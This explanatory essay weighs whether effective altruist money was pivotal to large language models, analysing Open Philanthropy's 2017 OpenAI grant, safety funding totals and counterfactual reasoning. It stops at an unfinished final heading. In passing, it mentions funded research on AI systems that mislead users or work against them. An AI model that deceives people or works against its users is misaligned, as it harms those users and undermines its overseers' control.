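# Would large language models exist without effective altruist money?

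## What is being claimed, and what would make it true?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. It grew out of Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded in 2009 and whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement took its present name in 2011. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has long received much more of the movement's money than AI. But some EA donors count the dangers of AI among their top priorities and fund AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by making them do what people intend. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin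 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, made its first AI safety grant in 2015 and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Other donors with ties to the movement were among the first investors in Anthropic.

Both companies build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then tuned by its developers to be useful. So people who feared powerful AI helped pay for companies that make it, and others now dispute whether LLMs would exist without their money.

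In September 2026, just after several AI leaders called for slower development because of catastrophic risks, the Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism (EA), the philosophy it saw behind the warnings. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and that the Trump adviser David Sacks placed EA-linked groups in a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), opponents of regulation used the attacks to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) then described a memo circulating in the White House, in which a political adviser to Trump claimed that EA "built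 the AI-doom pipeline". The memo called the ties between the movement and the siblings who run Anthropic, Dario and Daniela Amodei, "The Anthropic knot". Both Amodeis reject the label of effective altruist.

In the White House version, EA slows AI down, but other critics accuse it of speeding AI up. Émile Torres, a philosopher and long-standing opponent of the movement, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that EA has grown too close to the AI companies to restrain them. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the most detailed criticism in *What just happened* (2026), a series of essays on the past decade of AI alignment (the part of safety research concerned with giving AI systems the right goals).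 He describes the field as "one of the biggest forces pushing AI capabilities forward".

Both charges could be right, since the same donors can fund both the warnings and the companies that the warnings are about. But much of the evidence on either side consists of personal and financial ties, such as marriages, shared houses and payments. These ties show that influence was possible. To learn whether it mattered, we have to consider the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the EA donors had kept their money.

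### Three positions

*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) collects messages that Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace wrote to explain why they were closing an office for people working on catastrophic risk. Both helped to run Lightcone, the Berkeley organisation that maintained the office and the online forum LessWrong. Habryka wrote that alignment ideas, the EA community and the rationality community (the circle around LessWrong, which took up AI risk early) had "played a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought they had probably had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", that is, on how soon powerful AI arrives. One reason he gave was that talk of AI risk had made people excited about building powerful AI. Another was that research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model towards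 answers that people prefer, had in his view removed an obstacle to selling AI products and so drawn in investment.

Habryka was testifying against his own interest, since he had spent almost a decade building infrastructure for the community he was now blaming. But he was recording impressions for colleagues after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had badly shaken his trust in the movement, and he said he felt "quite uncertain". The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the passage in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) and called the movements' influence "truly remarkable", though he was much happier about it than Habryka was. So one can believe that EA was pivotal without believing that it did harm.

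Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, takes close to the opposite view of the $30 million grant. In comments on the EA Forum, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without it at "effectively 0%". He hopes that taking part slowed things down, and is "quite skeptical" that it sped them up. Moskovitz knows the events first-hand and has sat on another AI lab's board through many funding rounds, but he is also the donor whose judgement is in question. His claim is only about OpenAI, so anyone who concludes from it that LLMs would have come anyway must also assume either that OpenAI would have built the same models with other people's money or that a different company would have built them.

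David Manheim, who writes on AI risk, holds a view between these two. He thinks safety-minded founders affected when LLMs arrived and what they were like, but that someone would eventually have noticed that bigger models work better. Without those founders, in his view, LLMs would have arrived later, then improved faster and met with far less concern for safety. He makes the case through an invented history, which he says isn't evidence.

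The three disagree less than it seems. Habryka is talking about ideas, communities and timing, while Moskovitz is talking about one sum of money and whether one company would have started without it. A reader could consistently accept Moskovitz's zero, Habryka's "quite large" effect and most of Manheim's account.

### Which cause, and which effect?

"EA influence" covers at least four things. The first is money for safety research, which goes mostly to universities and non-profits. The second is money for the AI companies that build models, which pays for computers and salaries. The third is researchers who came from the movement or related communities and took jobs at those companies, usually with salaries funded by ordinary investors. The fourth is ideas, especially that machines could one day outthink people and that somebody ought to prepare.

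EA might also have affected LLMs in different ways: whether they exist, when they arrived, or their character, meaning how they behave, what risks they carry and how careful their makers are. The first two overlap, because "would LLMs exist?" normally means "would they exist by now?". OpenAI published GPT-3, the model that first showed many researchers what scale could do, in the middle of 2020, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. If everything had happened two years later without EA, there would still be chatbots by December 2026. With a five-year delay, there would be something like GPT-3 but nothing like ChatGPT, and with a delay of more than about six and a half years, there would be neither. Anybody who says that LLMs would not exist without EA is therefore claiming either that they would have been delayed by several years or, much more boldly, that nobody would ever have built them.

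Showing that one cause led to one effect doesn't show that another cause led to another effect. For example, Ngo recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founding figure of the rationalists, introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel, whose fund went on to invest. If that introduction made DeepMind possible, then a person and his ideas helped to found a leading lab. But the introduction happened in 2010, before effective altruism had its name, and needed no EA money.

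The second essay in Ngo's series describes how people at OpenAI who saw themselves as working on alignment helped to scale up its language models and tune them with human feedback. If Ngo is right that this work led to useful chatbots sooner, then people connected with the safety movement affected the timing. It would follow that donors did too only if their money had put those people at OpenAI or kept the company going.

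Money for safety research could equally well have changed what LLMs are like without changing when they appeared. For example, a grant to a university group studying why models mislead their users may make later models more honest without making the next one arrive any sooner. Safety research could also have made LLMs appear sooner. If Habryka is right about RLHF, work intended as safety research made the products easier to sell. Where money went to a company, its direct effect was to help that company survive or grow, and whether the technology depended on the company is a separate question.

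The claim that LLMs would not exist without EA money combines one of the narrower causes, money, with the largest effect, whether LLMs exist at all. It is therefore harder to establish than most related claims, and refuting it rules out little else. EA ideas, for example, might still have shifted the arrival of LLMs by years.

### Who would have paid instead?

The usual way to check a causal claim is the but-for test, under which X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. The test works well unless something else could have taken X's place.

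Suppose a new lab needs $30 million to get through its first years, and any of three donors, Ada, Bruno and Clara, would pay the whole sum. Ada pays. If she had refused, Bruno would have paid, and if he had refused too, Clara would have. The lab would have opened without Ada's money, so she fails the but-for test, as do Bruno and Clara, who gave nothing. Yet Ada's money bought the lab's computers. Philosophers call this preemption, in which one cause produces an effect and prevents a backup cause from producing it instead.

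If each of the three donors had instead given the full $30 million the lab needed, it would have had $90 million. The lab would still have opened if any one of them had given nothing, because either of the other two gifts would have been enough alone. This is called overdetermination. Strangely, none of the donors then counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though the lab would never have opened if all three had given nothing.

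In most real cases, the backup funding is seldom as good as the original. Replaceability is how far other money or people would have filled the gap. If others would have found only $18 million in Ada's absence, they would have replaced 60 per cent of her gift, and its net effect on the lab's budget was $12 million. A gift of *G* dollars, of which others would have replaced a share *r*, adds (1 − *r*)*G*, so a fully replaceable gift adds nothing to the budget. Even then, the gift may matter if the replacement money would have come nine months later, because the lab could have lost staff or fallen behind a rival in the meantime. The effect also depends on what Bruno does with the $30 million that Ada has saved him. If he puts it into a rival lab, her gift has increased total spending on AI even though it made no difference to the lab she funded.

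Ngo objects to excusing anyone on these grounds. If two groups both do something harmful, and the harm would still have happened if only one of them had acted, he considers both responsible. He thinks the argument that "it would have happened anyway" did damage because people at AI companies could always imagine a counterfactual that excused what they already wanted to do. His central example is the email in which Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk what became OpenAI. Altman argued that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

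This argument is persuasive about blame. People who hire a getaway driver are still guilty even if another driver was available that night. But the argument doesn't settle what would have happened without the money, because a donor can be fully responsible for a grant that didn't change the outcome.

The answer to the causal question depends partly on who the substitutes are, as Ngo's essays point out. If Bruno and Clara are effective altruists like Ada, each of the three fails the but-for test, but the movement as a whole passes it, because without any of its money the lab would stay shut. If Bruno is Microsoft, the movement fails too. Ngo thinks the release of ChatGPT was partly a case where the substitutes came from the same movement, because the rivals most likely to have launched something similar were also researchers who justified their work in the name of alignment. So "somebody else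 would have done it" is an incomplete answer unless we know whether that somebody would still have been there, with the same money and convictions, in a world without EA.

### Why the money and the labs would appear together anyway

Effective altruist money and leading AI labs are found in the same places and often in the same circles of friends. One would expect this overlap even if no grant had made any difference.

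One reason is a common cause, a third factor that produces two things without either causing the other. In the early 2010s few people believed that machines as capable as humans might arrive within their lifetimes. Those who did had grounds both to worry and to build. Some funded safety research and others founded labs, and because there were so few of them, they knew each other. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Dario Amodei was debating the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in the technology industry. Alexander uses this to argue that Amodei's warnings aren't a sales pitch, but it also suggests that Amodei was interested in powerful AI before any EA investment in his company.

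Habryka saw this difficulty in his own argument. He noticed that people worried about AI had been responsible for a large share of the progress towards it, and took that as a sign of counterfactual influence. But he added that the movement might simply attract clever people, open to odd ideas, who might have pushed AI forward anyway. He thought this somewhat less likely, without giving a reason.

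The common-cause explanation weakens the case that money mattered much more than it weakens the case that ideas did. Amodei's debating partners in 2013 included the people who had done most to spread the belief that powerful AI was coming. If future founders held that belief because of them, then the common cause was part of the influence Habryka describes, and it reached the labs without grants.

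The other reason is reverse causation. Progress in AI may have drawn in safety money, rather than safety money producing the progress. Cowen wrote in his comment on Habryka's message, "No progress, no real interest in safety issues." Moskovitz's account of his own giving fits this explanation. He said he and his colleagues thought they were underfunding work on catastrophic risks, partly because over about five years he had come to expect advanced AI sooner.

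Dates can show that some grants weren't responses to particular AI advances. A grant from 2017 wasn't a response to ChatGPT, which appeared five years later, but it could easily have been a response to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Cause and effect are much harder to separate for money that arrived after 2022, because by then every new model gave donors another reason to give.

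## How much effective altruist money went into AI, and what did it buy?

Around 2018 the Stanford Social Innovation Review put Open Philanthropy's donations for AI safety at about $51 million. About 59 per cent of that was the $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was building AI. OpenAI was then a non-profit and did some safety research, but the grant was for general support, and most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance the state of the art, according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). Only the other $21 million paid for safety research in the strict sense.

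The money should therefore be counted in three separate categories: grants for safety research, grants to organisations that build AI, and purchases of shares in AI companies.

### Grants for safety research

Open Philanthropy has been by far the largest EA funder of safety research. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put its grants for the field at $330 million by 2023, or about $300 million excluding OpenAI. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the grantmaker committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all the years to 2023 combined.

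The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* gives its yearly totals across all causes from 2019 to 2025 as $2 million, $5 million, $20 million, $16 million, $33 million, $41 million and $35 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about $29.4 million of the 2025 grants, or 86 per cent, as AI funding. AI's share was probably smaller in earlier years, which would put the fund's AI giving up to 2025 at no more than about $131 million (86 per cent of the $152 million total).

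The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until its managers closed it in 2026. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that it paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants between May 2023 and March 2024, an average of $38,000. The FTX Future Fund, which belonged to FTX's foundation, lasted less than a year. By June 2022, five months before FTX went bankrupt, it had made $132 million in grants and investments, including $20 million for AI (FTX Future Fund, 2022).

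| Safety research grants, $ million | To end of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total to 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving, without OpenAI | about 300 | 168 | 351 | about 820 | over 1,000 |
| SFF, all causes | 76 | 41 | 35 | 152 | 20 to 40 |
| FTX Future Fund, AI only | 20 | none | none | 20 | none |
| LTFF, AI only | about 10 | unreported | unreported | over 10 | unreported |

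If 86 per cent of SFF's money went to AI, the four funders together gave a little under $1 billion to AI by the end of 2025 (820 + 131 + 20 + 10 = $981 million).

That sum is rough because Coefficient Giving's figures are commitments, which grantees may receive over several years, and because people define AI safety differently. For technical safety research alone, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives $400 million for 2025, counting both the main AI fund and a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Totals from the public grants database are too low. Manifund (2026) found that the database omits Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, and a commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) thought it might be missing as much as half of the 2025 spending on catastrophic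 risks. These disagreements could move the total by a few hundred million dollars, which is little compared with what companies spend on AI.

### What the safety grants bought

The grants mostly bought people's time. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation in Berkeley, after giving it $500,000 the year before. Open Philanthropy still had strong reservations about MIRI's approach, but a respected machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI expected to spend the money mainly on salaries. Logical induction plays no part in how LLMs work. If the grant brought LLMs any closer, it did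 so indirectly, by helping to pay people who talked and wrote about powerful AI.

Training programmes have a more direct connection to the companies, because a grant to a non-profit can supply an AI company with employees even if the company receives none of the money. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project at Stanford that became MATS, a programme that prepares people for careers in AI safety. MATS started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS alumni make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies.

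Some grants paid for computers or software. Open Philanthropy gave nearly $2.6 million to the University of California, Berkeley, so that Jacob Steinhardt's lab could buy computing power for safety research. The largest AI grant that the FTX Future Fund described was $5 million for Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant called Elicit with language models. The fund justified the grant as research on how people can supervise AI systems, but Ought was also making a useful product, so it is debatable whether the money should count as spending on safety or on LLM products. Either way, Ought built Elicit on existing models, and GPT-3 was already two years old by 2022.

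The newest grants are far bigger. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against their users. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still makes smaller grants. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts; $1.6 million for MIRI; and $548,000 for METR, which tests what AI models can do.

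### Money for organisations that build AI

The other two accounts are short.

| Account | Payment | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million, at $10 million a year |
| Equity | Anthropic's first funding round, which Tallinn led and Moskovitz joined | May 2021 | $124 million from all investors |
| Equity | FTX and its sister firm Alameda in Anthropic's second round | April 2022 | about $500 million of $580 million |

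Tallinn had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, but the amount isn't public.

The one FTX purchase was larger than all the safety research grants the four funders had made by the end of 2023, which total about $395 million if SFF's AI share was 86 per cent throughout. Unlike a donor, an investor hopes to get the money back with a profit, and can then give it away. Some of the recent growth in safety funding is a case of reverse causation, because the money comes from the AI boom. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, other funders want to know how to spend billions of dollars from the employees of AI companies.

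### Compared with the cost of building AI

The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that companies around the world put between $26 billion and $39 billion into AI in 2016. By about 2018, Open Philanthropy had given $51 million to AI in total, including the OpenAI grant. Even if it had spent all of that in a single year, and McKinsey's lower figure were the right one, its share would have been 0.2 per cent:

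$51 million ÷ $26,000 million = 0.002

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest an initial $1 billion in OpenAI, about 33 times Open Philanthropy's $30 million.

By 2026 both sides of the comparison had grown enormously. At the start of the year Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion on data centres and other capital goods, most of it for AI. Against that, one can set the $1 billion or more from Coefficient Giving and the amounts that the *AI safety funder bulletin* expects from three other funders: $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, and $30 million from SFF. Together they come to $1.48 billion:

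$1.48 billion ÷ $650 billion = 0.0023, or 0.23 per cent

The four companies spend that much in about 20 hours. Even 0.23 per cent overstates how much EA money is driving AI, because that money pays for safety research. The companies' capital spending pays for the machines that train and run the models, and EA's share of that cost is close to zero.

### How much can a small share rule out?

These ratios mean that LLM development today does not depend on EA money. If every EA donor stopped giving tomorrow, many safety organisations would have to close, but the companies would keep building data centres and training models at almost the same rate.

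If Coefficient Giving reaches $1 billion in 2026, about four-fifths of the four funders' safety grants will have come after 2023, too late to have helped produce GPT-3 or ChatGPT. Any argument that EA money brought about LLMs therefore has to rest on the far smaller sums that came earlier.

Those early sums could still have mattered. A share of total spending measures influence only if every dollar has about the same effect, which is seldom true in a young field. Most of the billions in McKinsey's estimate had nothing to do with language models, and work on language models was still cheap. OpenAI trained the first GPT, published in June 2018, in a month on eight graphics processors. A few people with secure salaries and a modest number of machines could do work that later attracted billions. A young organisation can also fail because it lacks a few million dollars, however much the rest of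 the industry is spending. The 2017 grant equals 0.005 per cent of capital spending in 2026, but we can't infer from that percentage what OpenAI could have done in 2018 without the grant.

EA funders make the same argument about their own successes. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote in his letter that early bets compound, and gave MATS as an example. He also takes credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, when few other philanthropists took the risks seriously. If $250,000 could start a programme that now trains hundreds of people a year, then $30 million could have changed the course of a company. A funder can't claim large effects for its small early grants to safety groups and then dismiss the OpenAI grant because it was small. (Moskovitz doesn't do this, since his defence rests on replaceability and not on size.)

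Still, a small early gift isn't necessarily influential. Around the same time, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave $125 million over three years to his own AI research institute, the Stanford Social Innovation Review reported. That was four times the OpenAI grant, which also ran over three years, yet hardly anyone argues that LLMs exist because of it. Whether an early gift mattered depends on what the recipient would have had to give up without it. The 2017 grant's $10 million a year should therefore be compared with OpenAI's budget before Microsoft invested.

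## Would OpenAI have existed and survived without the 2017 grant?

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015, fifteen months before Open Philanthropy made its grant. OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016 without any money from Open Philanthropy. So the grant can't explain why OpenAI started. It might explain why OpenAI was still running in July 2019, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, or how much its researchers had achieved by then.

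Moskovitz appears in OpenAI's founding story, though not as a donor. In June 2015 Altman emailed Musk a plan for a new AI lab and proposed five people to govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz. Moskovitz did not join the board. The Verge (2026) lists the email among the exhibits from this year's trial, in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose.

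### What Open Philanthropy wanted from the grant

OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a larger grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend on anything. In return, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with one other director for overseeing its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no equity.

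Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", though it also expected the money itself to do some good. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to such an organisation early. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research.

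Open Philanthropy also explained that it usually avoided supplying a large part of any organisation's income, but was willing to give this much because OpenAI had "significant sources of revenue" elsewhere. This is useful evidence because Open Philanthropy published it in 2017, years before anyone blamed the grant for ChatGPT.

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant. They are a reason to doubt that it judged OpenAI very impartially, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI needed the money.

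### How much of OpenAI's budget did it cover?

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* reproduces figures from the yearly tax returns OpenAI filed as a non-profit. The last column below shows $10 million as a share of that year's spending, assuming OpenAI received one instalment a year.

| Year | Donations, $ million | Spending, $ million | Net assets at year end, $ million | Grant as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
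| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 | none |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 | 35% |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 | 19% |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 (non-profit only) | 30.8 | unknown |

The 2019 spending figure leaves out most of OpenAI's costs because it covers only the non-profit. In March of that year, OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property to a new for-profit subsidiary. If the whole organisation spent at least as much in 2019 as in 2018, the last instalment of the grant covered less than a fifth of its spending that year.

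The timing of the instalments is also slightly uncertain. According to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a copy of the 2018 return, an unnamed donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. The donor could be the video game developer Gabe Newell, who gave $20 million in 2018. It could also be Open Philanthropy, if it paid its last two instalments together. In that case, its payments in 2018 would equal 39 per cent of OpenAI's spending that year.

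Either way, this was a large share, and OpenAI had little cash in reserve. It began 2018 with $6.5 million in cash, less than three months' spending at the 2017 rate, and owed $3 million to its directors or senior staff. If the first $10 million had never arrived and nothing had replaced it, OpenAI would have run out of cash before the end of 2017.

Computing was driving OpenAI's costs up. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, so one year's instalment of the grant would have paid that bill with $2 million left over. In 2018 it spent $15.4 million on staff and about $31 million on things outside the categories that Civic Intelligence lists. Those categories include salaries, rent, travel and legal fees, so most of the $31 million was probably spent on computing.

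Little of the money can have gone to language models. OpenAI's reported technical achievements for 2018 were a robot hand that could handle objects and a system that played the video game Dota 2. The first GPT came out that year and was cheap to train. With less money, OpenAI could have cut back its robotics and games work and kept its language work, but nobody there knew yet which project would matter most. Altman testified that success at Dota in 2017 convinced the founders that they needed far more computing power, so the games work may have helped bring about the later, larger language models.

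### Who else was paying?

OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing against Musk that it received about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was 23 per cent of that.

| Donor | Amount, $ million |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk | about 38 |
| Open Philanthropy | 30 |
| Gabe Newell | 20 |
| Sam Altman | 3.75 |
| Everyone else | about 41 |

Musk's total includes $12.7 million in office rent and comes from the judge's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The figure for Newell's gift comes from PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018*, and the figure for Altman's comes from Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The last row is the remainder.

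Some of that remainder was also effective altruist money. Tallinn was among the new donors OpenAI (2018) announced in February 2018. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running account of the trial, reports that FTX's sister firm Alameda gave as well. The sums aren't public, so 23 per cent is a minimum for the movement's share. But the biggest known donors apart from Open Philanthropy were outside the movement. So was the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who increased his contribution in February 2018.

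Musk claims that OpenAI depended on his money, much as critics claim it depended on Open Philanthropy's. "Without me, it would not exist," he testified, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), and an expert witness he had hired attributed much of OpenAI's value to his contributions. Musk was seeking up to $134 billion in damages, so he had a strong incentive to make his gifts look indispensable. Still, he gave $38 million from 2016 onwards, while Open Philanthropy gave $30 million from 2017 onwards. If the smaller, later grant was enough to make OpenAI's survival depend on one donor, Musk's gifts were too.

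The nearest thing to a test came when Musk stopped his regular donations. He had been giving $5 million a quarter, twice the rate of Open Philanthropy's grant. In September 2017, during a dispute over control of a possible for-profit company, he told the other founders that he would no longer fund them without a firm commitment to the non-profit. He ended the quarterly gifts but kept paying OpenAI's rent. OpenAI survived, and the donations it received rose by half in 2018.

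This is good evidence that OpenAI could replace a major donor. But it did so while Open Philanthropy was still paying. If the grant instalments arrived on schedule, the 2018 total includes at least one of them. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have coped with neither Musk's quarterly money nor the grant.

### Moskovitz's case

Moskovitz reached his estimate of "effectively 0%" after rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky. The dates support his view that OpenAI would have started without the grant, but his critics mostly worry about whether the grant gave OpenAI more money or better terms than it could have found elsewhere.

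Moskovitz thinks that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner. Or its other early funders might have promised more. He recalls Altman's attitude as relaxed: "hey would you like to join in on this?"

One reader objected that a board seat is a lot to give up, and asked why OpenAI would do so if it had easier ways to get the money. Moskovitz replied that young companies routinely give seats to large funders and want a good relationship with them. That is normal practice among start-ups, and it fits the fact that Open Philanthropy proposed the arrangement. But Moskovitz has a stake in the answer, because if the grant made no difference to OpenAI's growth, he is not responsible for speeding up a technology he considers dangerous.

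### Could thirty million dollars have bought luck?

Another reader pressed him on the years between the grant and Microsoft's investment. Frontier research is unpredictable, and when an expensive experiment fails, the money a lab has left may determine whether it adjusts the settings and tries again or abandons the idea. On this view, OpenAI needed an impressive result to attract big investors, and the grant paid for more attempts.

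The reader illustrated this with an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for a breakthrough. If OpenAI can afford *n* draws, its chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The grant pays for 30 more draws, so it raises the chance by

0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.99³⁰) = 0.99ⁿ × 0.26

The grant matters only if all the other draws fail, and it then has a 26 per cent chance of rescuing the lab.

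| Money OpenAI would have had without the grant | Chance without it | Chance with it | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 |
| $1,000 million | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 |

The gain is more than 8,000 times larger in the poorer case. The reader accepted this and agreed that the grant would have made little difference if OpenAI had much more money available.

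OpenAI received about $103 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020, some of it after the Microsoft deal. That total puts it near the top row. With 103 draws, the grant adds 9.2 percentage points. If other donors would have replaced $20 million of the $30 million grant, OpenAI would have had 123 draws without the grant and 133 with it, and the grant would add 2.8 points.

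These figures illustrate the argument and are not estimates, because the 1 per cent is invented. The model also assumes that every experiment costs the same and that the researchers learn nothing from failure.

Moskovitz rejected the analogy for a different reason. He argued that investors don't wait for one great breakthrough. To replace the grant, OpenAI would have had to raise $30 million at whatever valuation it could get, which takes a much less impressive model than raising $1 billion. At Vicarious, where he had been a board member, investors only needed to get excited about the story and see smaller milestones along the way. He seems right about OpenAI's survival. But a lab that raises less money, or raises it later, runs fewer experiments, so his objection doesn't remove the grant's effect on how fast OpenAI progressed.

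### Was other money available?

OpenAI received about 13 per cent of the $1 billion figure announced at its founding in donations over five years. Moskovitz pointed out that the founding donors had promised up to the full amount, which would put OpenAI near the bottom row of the table. But Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. In emails that OpenAI later published, Musk urged them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound "hopeless", and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. Musk might have made up for a missing grant in March 2017, when he was still giving, but six months later he was withholding money to get his way.

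Donations remained hard to find after he stopped. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. Altman told the court that the organisation had been running "on a shoestring", with very little cash to keep it going. Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* recounts that in 2022 Altman credited Hoffman with giving support when nobody else would, and called it "pretty existential".

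Yet in January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that some reputable people had a "*very* large appetite for investments" in OpenAI, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk said Gabe Newell gets 'two thumbs up from me'*. Altman testified that the $50 million fell far short of the hundreds of millions and eventually billions required, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Brockman and Altman both had reasons to slant their accounts. Brockman was writing to a donor who had lost confidence in the project. Altman was defending the switch to a for-profit structure, which is easier to justify if charity could not have paid for OpenAI's plans.

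The two accounts are consistent if donations were scarce but investment was readily available. Many people who would not donate $10 million would invest it in a company that might make them rich. In that case, of Moskovitz's two alternatives, OpenAI becoming a for-profit earlier is more likely than donors giving more.

OpenAI could have become a for-profit company early enough to survive without the grant. The $30 million covered seven months of spending at the 2018 rate. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018, more than ten months before the Microsoft deal, and he had been discussing a commercial venture with Microsoft since March. Microsoft had also supplied discounted computing power since 2016, so it already knew OpenAI's work and might have rescued it. But OpenAI would have negotiated with less cash and perhaps weaker research results.

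In 2017 Musk also proposed funding OpenAI by attaching it to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". The other founders did not accept, and Musk left the board in February 2018. If OpenAI had had $10 million less, they might have found the proposal harder to refuse. If they had accepted, OpenAI's researchers would have kept their jobs and computers, but under a different owner and perhaps with different projects.

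The chance that OpenAI would have closed without the grant therefore looks small, though "effectively 0%" is too confident. Cuts or a worse deal in 2018 were much more likely. The grant may even have slowed OpenAI down, as Moskovitz hopes, by letting it delay the search for investors who could pay for far more computing. But it also paid for some of the research that made OpenAI attractive to Microsoft, and the accounts can't show which effect was larger.

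### Was it a good grant?

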